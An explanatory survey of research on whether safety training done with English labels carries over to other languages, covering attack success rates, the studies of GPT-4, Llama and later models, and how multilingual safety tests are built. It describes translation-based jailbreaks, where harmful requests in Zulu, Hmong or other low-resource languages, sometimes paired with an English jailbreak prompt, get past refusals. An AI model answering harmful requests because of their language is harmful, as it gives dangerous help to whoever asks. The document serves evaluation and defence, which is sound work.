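# Cross-lingual transfer of safety behavior trained on English-only labels

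## What does it mean for English safety training to carry over to other languages?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to decline harmful requests during a late stage of their training. Developers collect requests that a model should decline, have people or other models judge possible answers, and train the model on those judgements. Most of this data is in English, but people use the model in hundreds of languages, many of them absent from the safety data. Whether it declines a harmful request in one of those languages depends on how far the English examples generalize.

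Cross-lingual transfer occurs when behavior trained with data in one language also appears in a language that the data did not contain. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that safety behavior learned in English does not transfer reliably. It may still transfer often or rarely, depending on the language, the model's training and how testers measure transfer.

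### From web text to refusals

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This is how it learns grammar and facts, and how it forms any connections between languages.

English dominates the text used to pre-train these models. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced a multilingual safety test, reports that English makes up 92.65% of the pre-training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and 89.70% for Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Most of the remainder in Llama 2 is programming code and other unidentified text, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), so all other human languages together make up about 2%. English is less dominant on the web, where it accounted for 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical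 trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These figures count sites and don't measure how much text each one holds.

The balance has shifted since, more than the percentages suggest. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gave 8% of the data mix to multilingual text, a share the team chose by experiment to balance English and multilingual test scores. But the whole corpus had also grown, from 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to about 15 trillion. Multiplying out, non-English text went from very roughly 36 billion tokens to 1.2 trillion, more than a thirtyfold increase. (OpenAI has not published the mix for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can do this sum for it.)

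A pre-trained model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or decline the ones it should. Post-training teaches it to do both, using safety labels for the second. These labels are human or machine judgements that mark a request as harmful, or one response as safer than another. Developers use them in three main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good answers to sample prompts, and the model is trained to imitate those answers. When a prompt is harmful, the good answer is a refusal, in which the model recognises the request as harmful and declines to help.

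In reinforcement learning with a reward model, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer. The language model then generates answers to further prompts, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

Preference tuning uses the same kind of comparison but without a separate reward model. Each training item is a prompt with two answers, one marked better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The most common form is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The Llama 3 team combined DPO with supervised fine-tuning over several rounds, arguing that more complex reinforcement learning tends to be less stable and harder to scale.

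*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was made by tuning GPT-3 on judgements from about 40 contractors. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts. The reward model used 33,000, and contractors ranked four to nine answers to each. Over 96% of the data were in English. InstructGPT is better seen as a template for later safety training than as an example of it, because the contractors' judgements during training put helpfulness first even when a request was potentially harmful. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, which were very rare in its tuning data, whereas plain GPT-3 usually did not. This was an early hint of transfer, but refusing some instructions is a narrower behavior than following instructions in general, and it may not transfer equally well.

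### Languages with much data and little

Whether safety behavior carries over to a language presumably depends on how much text in that language the model was trained on. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual measure of how much data a language has. It sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes, based on the amount of unlabelled text, measured in Wikipedia pages, and the number of labelled datasets listed in two large catalogues. Labelled datasets contain text that people have annotated for tasks such as translation or question answering.

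| Class | Data available | Example | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dominant online presence, heavy investment in datasets | English | 7 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 | About as much text as class 5, fewer labelled datasets | Polish | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too few labelled datasets | Thai | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | Yoruba | 19 | 300 million |
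| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled datasets | Tajik | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 0 | Virtually no text or datasets | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |

The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resource class. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba with 47 million native speakers and Polish with 40 million, yet Polish is two classes higher. Tajik has 8.4 million and is in class 1, while Belarusian has 5.1 million and is in class 3.

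Most safety papers merge the six classes into three groups, high-, mid- and low-resource, but they draw the lines in different places. Ivanova objects that one widely used multilingual refusal dataset uses Polish and Thai to represent less-resourced languages, although both have far more language technology than Yoruba. So a claim that refusal "works in low-resource languages" can mean different things depending on which languages the testers chose. The classes are also only a proxy, since Joshi and colleagues counted Wikipedia pages and catalogue entries around 2020, while what matters for a language model is its own pre-training text, which its developer may never have disclosed.

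### Counting failures

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that receive a harmful, on-topic answer. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) had human annotators label each answer as engaging with the harmful request, refusing it, or unclear (for example, complete nonsense). Only answers that engaged with the request counted towards the ASR.

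To see why the unclear answers matter, suppose testers write 100 harmful requests in English and have them translated into a second language. They run both sets on a model before and after safety training that uses only English labels.

| Test | Harmful answers | Refusals | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, before | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| English, after | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| Second language, before | 70 | 8 | 22 |
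| Second language, after | 28 | 50 | 22 |

After training, the ASR is 3% in English and 28% in the second language. The cross-lingual safety gap is the failure rate in another language minus the failure rate on the same prompts in English, here 25 percentage points. This gap doesn't measure how much of the training transferred. The ASR in the second language fell from 70% to 28% without any training examples in that language, so the training had roughly half the effect there that it had in English. Measuring transfer requires the ASR from before training, which tests of finished commercial models nearly always lack.

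The 22 nonsense answers are harmless only because the model could not follow the prompt or write the language. They lower the ASR, but they are not a result of safety training.

Some papers instead report a compliance rate, which can be a synonym for ASR or a looser measure. Ivanova defines it as one minus the refusal rate, so any response that isn't a refusal counts as compliance. For Belarusian prompts on one model, Ivanova's compliance rate was 24% and the ASR was 16%. The definitions therefore need to be checked before comparing figures from different papers.

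### What English labels leave open

Labels can be wrong, or they can cover too little. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so some of their rankings must have been mistaken or at least arguable. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor, deals mainly with wrong labels. English-only safety labels cover too little even if every one of them is correct. Collecting more of them averages out the errors but adds no labels for requests in other languages, such as Tajik.

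Training on English-only labels adjusts the model until its answers to English prompts fit them. Two models could fit the labels equally well, yet one might refuse the Tajik version of a request while the other answers it. The model's behavior in Tajik depends on how pre-training connected Tajik to English and on chance effects in the tuning. Some harms also have no English original. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which an openly available OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Even flawless English labels might never cover such products.

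There are two rival expectations about how a model fills in the missing part.

The optimistic view is that the model learns "refuse harm" as a concept shared across its languages. An English sentence about poison and its Polish translation call for similar continuations, so representing them similarly helps a model predict text. If safety training then ties refusal to that shared representation, the model will also refuse in Polish, without any Polish safety labels. On this view, refusal should hold wherever the model understands the request and weaken only as comprehension does.

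The pessimistic expectation is that the model learns to react to English wording, so its safety behavior would not carry over to a language like Thai. *XSTest* (2023) tested models on harmless prompts that contain alarming words and found them refusing clearly innocent requests, a fault known as over-refusal. The paper attributes this to "lexical overfitting". If a word like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests during tuning, the model may have learned to refuse because of the word rather than the meaning of the whole prompt. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because a model may well represent "killing" and its Thai equivalent alike, in which case a crude reaction to single words could cross languages just as a refined grasp of harm would.

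The two accounts make different predictions. If refusal depends on English wording, it should fail in French and German as well as in Yoruba, except where shared vocabulary helps. If it depends on a shared concept, it should fail more often in languages the model handles less well. A mixture is also possible. For example, well-resourced languages might share a concept that barely extends to the rest. *All Languages Matter* leans towards a mixture, finding "some evidence" that English safety training generalizes but still calling for safety work directly in other languages.

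The shared-concept view, in its pure form, has trouble explaining competent harmful answers. If refusal fades only where comprehension does, a model that misses the harm in a request should also be unable to answer it competently. When it does answer competently, its capabilities have generalized to that input but its safety training has not. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) named this failure mismatched generalization, and distinguished it from competing objectives, in which a model's safety goals conflict with its other goals. Yong and colleagues apply the idea to natural languages in their GPT-4 study. They argue that GPT-4 was capable enough in low-resource languages to produce harmful content, while its safety training generalized poorly to those languages.

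The most worrying languages are therefore those the model knows moderately well, because it may know enough to give harmful help but not enough for its refusals to carry over. A model that knows almost nothing of a language is of little use to anyone seeking harmful help in it, and a model that knows the language very well may refuse as it does in English. Adding pre-training text in a language the model barely knows can thus make it less safe in that language before making it safer. More generally, *Jailbroken* argues that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that scale alone won't fix a mismatch between the two.

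### How English-centred the research is

Safety research pays little attention to languages other than English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and there is one each only in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The other 16 combine English with at least one more language. One dataset covers 106 languages through machine translation from English, while the other 143 together cover 31. The catalogue leaves out companies' private data, which could be more varied. It also consists mostly of material for testing, and only six datasets contain good example conversations made for training.

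*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found 118 English-only safety papers from 2024 and 35 that dealt with other languages. This means 77% of the papers were English-only, compared with 78% of the datasets. Chinese receives about a tenth as much attention as English. Around half of the English-only papers never mention which language they studied, so readers can easily mistake a finding about English for one about language models in general.

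The same survey found only five leading models whose developers report multilingual safety training. For most of the others, outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal in Thai, for example, is transfer from English or the result of training on Thai examples. A model's name can also be misleading. Meta pre-trained the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, on multiple languages but intended them for use in English. *Do You Know About My Nation?*, however, describes Llama 3 as safety-tuned for eight languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. A Thai refusal from a model with that tuning is not evidence of cross-lingual transfer, because its safety training included Thai.

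## Do translated and low-resource-language prompts get past refusals trained in English?

Translated prompts often got past refusals in 2023, when machine-translating harmful requests into Zulu bypassed GPT-4's refusals about half the time. In 2026, some models give harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 100 translated requests, while others do so for as many as a quarter. Nearly all the evidence comes from finished models, so it measures the cross-lingual safety gap rather than transfer from English-only labels.

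### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful English instructions in AdvBench into twelve languages. They sent the translations to a June 2023 version of GPT-4, adding nothing else to the prompts, and translated its answers back into English for labelling. The table gives their results for English and eight of the twelve languages.

| Language | Resource group in the study | Harmful answer (ASR) | Refusal | Unclear |
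|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (original prompts) | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Italian | High | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |
| Hindi | High | 6.54% | 91.92% | 1.54% |
| Ukrainian | Mid | 2.31% | 95.96% | 1.73% |
| Bengali | Mid | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Guarani | Low | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Zulu | Low | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |

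The rates for the other four languages (Mandarin, Arabic, Hebrew and Thai) were between 2.7% and 10.4%. No high- or mid-resource language reached 15%, and Italian prompts produced slightly fewer harmful answers than English ones (three compared with five).

Within the low-resource group, the attack success rate is a poor guide to how often GPT-4 refused. The rate was much lower for Hmong than for Scots Gaelic, but GPT-4 refused under 5% of the Hmong prompts and 45% of the Scots Gaelic ones. Two-thirds of the Hmong answers were unclear, as GPT-4 often just identified the language of such prompts or translated them into English.

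The best-known figure from Yong and colleagues' study, 79%, is the success rate of a hypothetical attacker who tries each prompt in all four low-resource languages and needs a harmful answer in only one. This attacker succeeded on 411 of 520 prompts (79.04%). The figure is a worst case across the languages, so adding a fifth could raise it but not lower it. The four languages' separate rates average 35%, which is closer to what someone using only one of them would see.

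Four tries help so much because GPT-4 tended to fail on different prompts in different languages. If failures in the four languages were completely unrelated, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - (1-0.53)(1-0.43)(1-0.29)(1-0.16) \approx 0.84$$

which is not far above the measured 79%. So whether a prompt got through in Zulu was probably only weakly related to whether it got through in Hmong.

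Later work often compares the 79%, which allows a try in each of four languages, with rates for one language at a time. Lemofouet and colleagues, for example, set it beside single-language rates below 15% for high-resource languages. The comparable four-language rates are 10.96% for high-resource languages and 21.92% for mid-resource ones. The gap between low- and high-resource languages is large either way, at 79% against 11% with four tries or 35% against 3% with one.

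Comparing translation with other attacks requires the same care. A jailbreak prompt is text that a user adds to a request to get round a model's safety training. The most popular one then succeeded on 56% of the same instructions in English, against 53% for plain translation into Zulu. It also drew more detailed answers, perhaps because GPT-4 writes better English than Zulu. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, so the company could have patched later models against this particular test.

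### Ordinary users and deliberate attackers

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) separates "unintentional" from "intentional" situations, because most people who write to a chatbot in Bengali do so because they speak it. In the unintentional situation, someone asks a harmful question in their own language and gets a harmful answer without trying to defeat any safeguard. In the intentional situation, an attacker combines a translated request with a jailbreak prompt.

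The MultiJail test set has 315 English prompts: 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of adversarial conversations that Anthropic released. Native speakers translated all of them into nine languages, and a second group of native speakers checked a sample. In the MultiJail study, a language is high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource by this definition, but Yong and colleagues counted it as mid-resource.

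The ordinary-user results, as the share of all answers that were unsafe, were:

| Prompts in | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

Prompts in the low-resource languages were about three times as likely to get an unsafe answer as prompts in the high-resource ones. The English figures are only two and three prompts out of 315, so ratios against English are not very reliable.

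GPT-4's unsafe rate in Bengali was 12.7% with human translations of the MultiJail prompts and 13.3% in the earlier study, which used machine translations of AdvBench on the same version of GPT-4. This similarity is reassuring about the method, but the choice of prompts can matter a great deal. In a pilot on ChatGPT, Deng and colleagues used only the 15 prompts in OpenAI's report that OpenAI had written to bypass safety mechanisms, and machine-translated them into 30 languages. The unsafe rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

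In deliberate attacks, most of the increase in unsafe responses came from the jailbreak prompt, which was in English. It raised GPT-4's unsafe rate on English requests from 0.95% to 28.25%. Translating the requests as well brought the average over the nine other languages to 40.71%. With the jailbreak prompt, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 72.06% in English and averaged 80.92% over the other languages. Unsafe rates under the jailbreak prompt also differed little between high- and low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suspect that the malicious instruction dominates the model's decision, so the language of the request has less effect.

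They too calculated a worst case, in which the attacker succeeds if any of the languages works. For GPT-4, the success rate was 27.30% with plain translations and 79.05% with the jailbreak prompt added. The second figure is close to Yong and colleagues' 79.04% only by coincidence, because it comes from different prompts, more languages, and an attack that doesn't rely on translation alone.

### Leaving out the irrelevant answers

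Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) report a third set of measurements for GPT-4 in *The Language Barrier*. They machine-translated harmful prompts into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages and used GPT-4 itself to classify the answers. The share of harmful answers was 0 to 2% in every high-resource language, including Turkish and Russian. In the low-resource languages, it ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo.

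These percentages have a different denominator from the ASR. Shen and colleagues first removed answers that were nonsensical or missed the instruction, and then calculated

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}$$

where "harmless" means a refusal. In high-resource languages this changes almost nothing, because GPT-4 followed at least 98% of the prompts. In Igbo it followed only 72%, so the harmful answers come to about 27% of all prompts rather than 38%. Across the nine low-resource languages, the range on that basis is roughly 18 to 27%.

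The reverse calculation, dropping the unclear answers from the earlier study, changes the results even more. Hmong rises from 29% to 86% and overtakes Zulu, at 76%. A share of all prompts gives the chance that a request leads to harm, while a share of the relevant answers is closer to how the model behaves when it has understood the prompt. Both denominators are valid, but results that use different ones can't go in the same ranking.

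Shen and colleagues then trained their own models on translated safety data, but the gains were much smaller in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Their GPT-4 figures, like those of the two earlier studies, established that English safety training could leave a large gap, but they are out of date and don't describe any current model.

### Commercial models improve while small open ones lag

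The simplest form of the 2023 attack has since stopped working on at least some commercial models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) report that single translated prompts were ineffective in four African languages, including Zulu, the language in which GPT-4 had done worst.

Results differ for small open models, whose weights anyone can download. Many of these studies use Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested it on 100 cases from HarmBench, another standard set, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Some cases asked for copyrighted song lyrics, which the model can't write fluently in Yoruba, so the main comparison used the 75 cases it could attempt in all six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other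 languages (9.3%) were unsafe. The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

With only 75 English prompts, zero failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the true gap could be smaller than the measured one. Meta reportedly safety-tuned Llama 3 in Hindi, among other languages, yet the model still gave at least five unsafe answers in Hindi. The note contrasts its 9.3% with the 79% for GPT-4, but this again compares an average over single languages with a worst case over four languages. The 35% average is a closer match, though it also comes from a different model, different prompts and mostly different languages.

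Results for this one model vary widely in Yoruba. By the note's count, its unsafe rate is at most 10.7%, while *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports a compliance rate of 82.9%. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the model refused none of the Yoruba prompts. Differences in prompts and graders must account for some of the spread. Misunderstandings may account for more, because when the model misunderstands a prompt, its answer counts as a missing refusal but not as a harmful answer.

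This outcome isn't inevitable for Yoruba speakers. In the same African-language study, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low ASR in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. It also understood the prompts well, so incomprehension doesn't explain the low score.

### Ten models in 79 languages

The broadest recent test found much larger failures. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, evaluated ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The main measure is a bypass rate, which covers only the prompts that a model answered safely in English:

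$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{safe in English and unsafe in the other language}}{\text{safe in English}}$$

The bypass rate is meant to separate failures that translation causes from failures the model already has in English, so it counts only prompts that the model answers safely in English. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 English prompts. When the prompts are translated, 20 of the 80 safe answers become unsafe, and 10 of the 20 unsafe answers become safe. The unsafe rate rises from 20% to 30%, a gap of 10 percentage points, but the bypass rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The bypass rate ignores answers that became safe, so it is usually larger than the gap and can't be negative.

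The bypass rate can also be well above zero when language makes no difference. If a model answers any harmful request unsafely one time in five, at random, in every language, its cross-lingual safety gap is zero. But 20% of the prompts it answered safely in English would get unsafe answers in Zulu, and the same share would get them on a second try in English. Real models are much less random than this, but part of their bypass rate may still come from randomness rather than translation.

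Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The failures clustered in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models. Migone cautions that this shared ranking is confounded by broken translations, so a family may look risky partly because the machine translator handles it badly. The models also differed in how strongly they followed the ranking, and these differences remained after every control in the study. Bad translations affect all the models, so they are a less plausible explanation for differences between them.

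The study does not provide a reliable ranking of the models. Migone calculated the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same answers, and nine of the ten models changed rank between them. A claim that one model resists translated prompts better than another may therefore depend on the choice of scheme, which few readers would notice.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same evaluation in more detail. The evaluation used prompts from five existing sets, including AdvBench and MultiJail, translated with commercial machine translation. An automated grader judged more than 210,000 answers, which works out at around 266 prompts per model and language. Between English and the low-resource languages, unsafe rates rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for the most affected models. They rose by less than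 6 points for some others because those models were already unsafe in English.

The same account reports 60 to 90% higher odds of an unsafe answer in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. Niger-Congo includes Zulu, Yoruba and Igbo. The failure rate rises by less than the odds, so a model that fails on 20% of prompts in the Indo-European group would fail on about 29 to 32% in the other two families. Basic word order, such as whether the verb comes before the object, made no meaningful difference. Welo Data thinks the pattern follows how much data each family has.

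I would treat these results with caution. Migone is a vice-president at the company (Welo Data, 2026), which sells multilingual evaluation. The company's account does not name the ten models or report how well the grader agreed with human experts. If this is the same evaluation, the models answered the prompts by early December 2025, so a paper dated October 2026 describes systems at least ten months old. The finding agrees in direction with every earlier study, so I would not discard it, but it is weak evidence about the newest models.

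### The safest models in 2026

In other results from 2026, translation alone rarely gets past some models' refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which also introduces a method for multilingual safety training, found that the open model Qwen-27B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.2% on Bengali prompts and 0.6% on Amharic and Basque ones. Olmo-32B, another open model, had an ASR of 25.1% in Bengali.

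These figures are hard to reconcile with a minimum mean bypass rate of 21.9%. If a model answers most of the prompts safely in English and gives almost no harmful answers in Amharic, its bypass rate in Amharic must be near zero. The results most likely differ because the studies used different models, prompts and graders. Graders are a source of error here. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes joint testing by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and government bodies from seven other countries and the European Union, in which automated judgements differed materially from those of human experts in several languages.

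*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models on 670 prompts in English and three other languages, scoring each model from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer answers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and over all four languages. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower over all four languages than in English. The drop is larger in the other three languages alone, because English makes up a quarter of the combined score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 over all four languages, which implies about 0.49 in the other three.

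Even so, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of language. English scores ranged from 0.20 for Mistral Large to 1.00, and three models did slightly better across all four languages than in English. But the test covered only those four languages, so it can't show how models behave in the hundreds of others.

Models aren't always safer in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), English was the least safe language for about a third of 61 model configurations. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in English and Hausa, using prompts based on West African threats. They likewise dispute that safety simply degrades in a low-resource language.

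The joint government testing translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and covered five categories of harm. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. This fits the 2023 finding that combining a jailbreak prompt with a translated request is more effective than using either alone. A low failure rate on plain translations therefore offers little assurance that a model will resist the combination.

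### What developers publish

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports safety scores across 50 languages as a percentage of the maximum possible. R1 scored 74.2% alone and 85.9% with DeepSeek's risk control system, an additional safeguard around the model. The paper gives 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.2% for a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

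The paper also counts "high-risk" languages, where a model scores below 60. R1 had none, even without the risk control system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had none, and GPT-4o had two. The count is useful for finding languages with very low scores, but it would miss a drop from 95 in English to 61 in Swahili. These models are also older, and their scores are not attack success rates.

R1 gains 12 points from the risk control system, so a product's refusal of a request in Swahili isn't enough to show transfer. The model may have generalized from English examples, or a separate safeguard may have blocked the request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable has additional safeguards for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a test of Fable in those areas measures the model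 and its safeguards together.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Overall rates like these don't show how a model behaves in a particular language. If 1% of the test prompts were in Yoruba and the model failed on all of them, its overall score would fall by at most one percentage point.

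## How is a multilingual safety test built?

To build a multilingual safety test, researchers choose harmful requests and languages, produce each request in each language, collect a model's answers, judge them, and turn the judgements into scores. A choice at any step can change which languages, and sometimes which models, look unsafe.

### Seed prompts and harm categories

Most tests start from seed prompts, which are harmful requests that already exist in one language. *All Languages Matter* introduced XSafety, a test with 14 categories: seven ordinary risk scenarios, six types of instruction-based attack, and one set on commonsense safety. Its builders took 200 prompts per category from existing single-language test sets and removed sentences tied to Chinese culture so that the rest would suit any language. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes XSafety as a translation of English prompts,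 but the removal of those sentences suggests that at least some of the source prompts were in Chinese.

Removing local content makes prompts easier to compare across languages, but it also limits the test to harms that are similar everywhere. *All Languages Matter* warns that its translated sentences may not represent harm in other cultures.

Some newer tests take their categories from the target countries instead. *BabelSafe* (2026), a test for safety classifiers, drew its categories and rules from 17 regional sources of AI regulation. It has 51,000 items in 13 language settings and treats Canadian French separately from French. *XL-SafetyBench* defines 25 subcategories of harm for each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws. These categories fit each country better, but a model's scores in two countries come from different requests, so comparing the scores does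 not measure a cross-lingual safety gap.

Seeds also differ in how the request is phrased. Some state it plainly, while others disguise it, for example as role-play. A disguise refined in English may work less well in translation, even if the model's safeguards are no stronger in the other language. This problem affected *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), which used English and Korean versions of 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. Experts had refined the prompts by repeatedly testing them on American models. Across 14 models, harm scores (from 0 to 100) averaged about 10 points lower in Korean.

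When the researchers then removed the disguises, leaving one or two plain sentences, the average difference in compliance between English and Korean shrank to about 0.9 percentage points. Some of this shrinkage is automatic, because the models complied with only 9.6% of the plain requests, which leaves little room for a difference. But the difference reversed among the five open-source models outside the Korean group. They complied 6 points more often in Korean, a weakness that the disguised prompts had hidden.

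### Choosing the languages

XSafety covers ten languages with very large numbers of speakers: English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve languages, including Hungarian, Serbian, Czech and Malay. It classifies them by their share of Common Crawl, and only Malay and Bengali count as low-resource.

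The availability of people to check the prompts often limits the choice of languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) presented the joint government testing discussed earlier, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The full report is *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes wanted a mix of higher- and lower-resource languages, and they had fluent speakers of the ten they tested: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

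A language model can write and check prompts in many more languages than a team of experts can. MSafeTemp, the dataset behind *How I Aligned Your Model*, came out in October 2026 and covers 60 languages. About two-thirds of them are European and only five are from sub-Saharan Africa (Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu), so its averages are weighted towards European languages.

| Test | Languages | Size | Source of prompts | Other-language versions |
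|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 10 | 28,000 prompts | 2,800 prompts from single-language test sets | Machine translation, then two rounds of professional proofreading |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | 45,000 items | English test sets, plus text from forums and social media in each language | Translation, localization and native text |
| Joint exercise | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | Three public test sets | Human and machine translation, with checks by native speakers |
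| MSafeTemp (HarmBench part) | 60 | 216,486 prompts | 200 English requests | Translation and localization by a language model |

The number of prompts in a test is a poor guide to how many different requests it covers. MSafeTemp's 216,486 prompts are all variations on 200 requests, while XSafety's 28,000 come from 2,800.

### From translation to native writing

Machine translation is the cheapest way to produce prompts in another language, and the least reliable. Ning and colleagues checked samples of prompts that a language model had translated and found errors in 71% of the Bengali ones and 36% of the Malay ones. They then had a model assess each translation on criteria that included whether it preserved the harmful intent and suited the local culture. The model revised the poor translations before people reviewed them. This process lowered the error rates to 12% for Bengali and 3% for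 Malay. Since the criteria went beyond accuracy, many of the translations first counted as errors were probably awkward or out of place rather than wrong.

Professional translators can catch more of these problems. They proofread every machine translation in XSafety twice, and more than 99% of a random 10% sample then passed inspection, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). The proofreading cost $3,000, or about 12 cents per translated prompt. Native speakers translated MultiJail, but *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found severe mistranslations in it. These had little effect on the overall results.

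Even a perfectly translated prompt can seem strange. Vij and colleagues note that English names left in a translated prompt make it a mixture of languages, and that some of their prompts mentioned Japanese media figures, who may be unfamiliar to a Swahili speaker. They recommend rewriting prompts for each culture, but caution that even rewritten prompts are hard to make equivalent.

Localized prompts replace such details with local ones. For 670 of their tasks, Lee and colleagues had native Korean speakers swap American institutions, places and people for Korean counterparts. They produced four versions of each task, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (American or Korean). Comparing the four separates the effect of language from the effect of setting. Changing the setting lowered harm scores by about 4 points on average, well under half the effect of changing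 the language.

Prompts that people write in their own language need no translation. The Aya red-teaming set contains harmful prompts that people wrote in eight languages and labelled as global or local. Ning and colleagues collected part of LinguaSafe from online forums and social media, citing earlier research that such text is often more toxic than translations from English. They filtered this text with two safety classifiers, so a harmful phrase in Serbian, for instance, may never enter the test if the classifiers miss it.

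The main drawback of native prompts is that they usually have no English version. A 20% failure rate on prompts from Malay forums could mean that the model is weak in Malay, or that these prompts are harder. Without matching English prompts, nobody can calculate the cross-lingual safety gap.

### How MSafeTemp combines them

MSafeTemp is meant to produce prompts that match across languages, as translations do, and contain local detail, as native writing does, without human authors. It divides each seed prompt into a frame (how the request is phrased) and a few words that make it harmful. For example, asking where to buy a substance is harmful if the substance is an illegal drug but not if it is baking soda.

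A language model replaces the harmful words with labelled slots, translates the frame and writes two paraphrases of it. A second model checks that the result still makes sense and keeps its meaning. Of 12,000 combinations of seed and language, 11,976 passed. The first model then fills the slots in three ways:

- Generic harmful terms give the translated version. Each frame gets up to five sets of terms, so a seed can have 15 such prompts per language.
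- Local groups, institutions or events give the localized version. They come from a "cultural card", a list that a model writes for each language.
- Harmless terms give a matched prompt that the model under test should answer.

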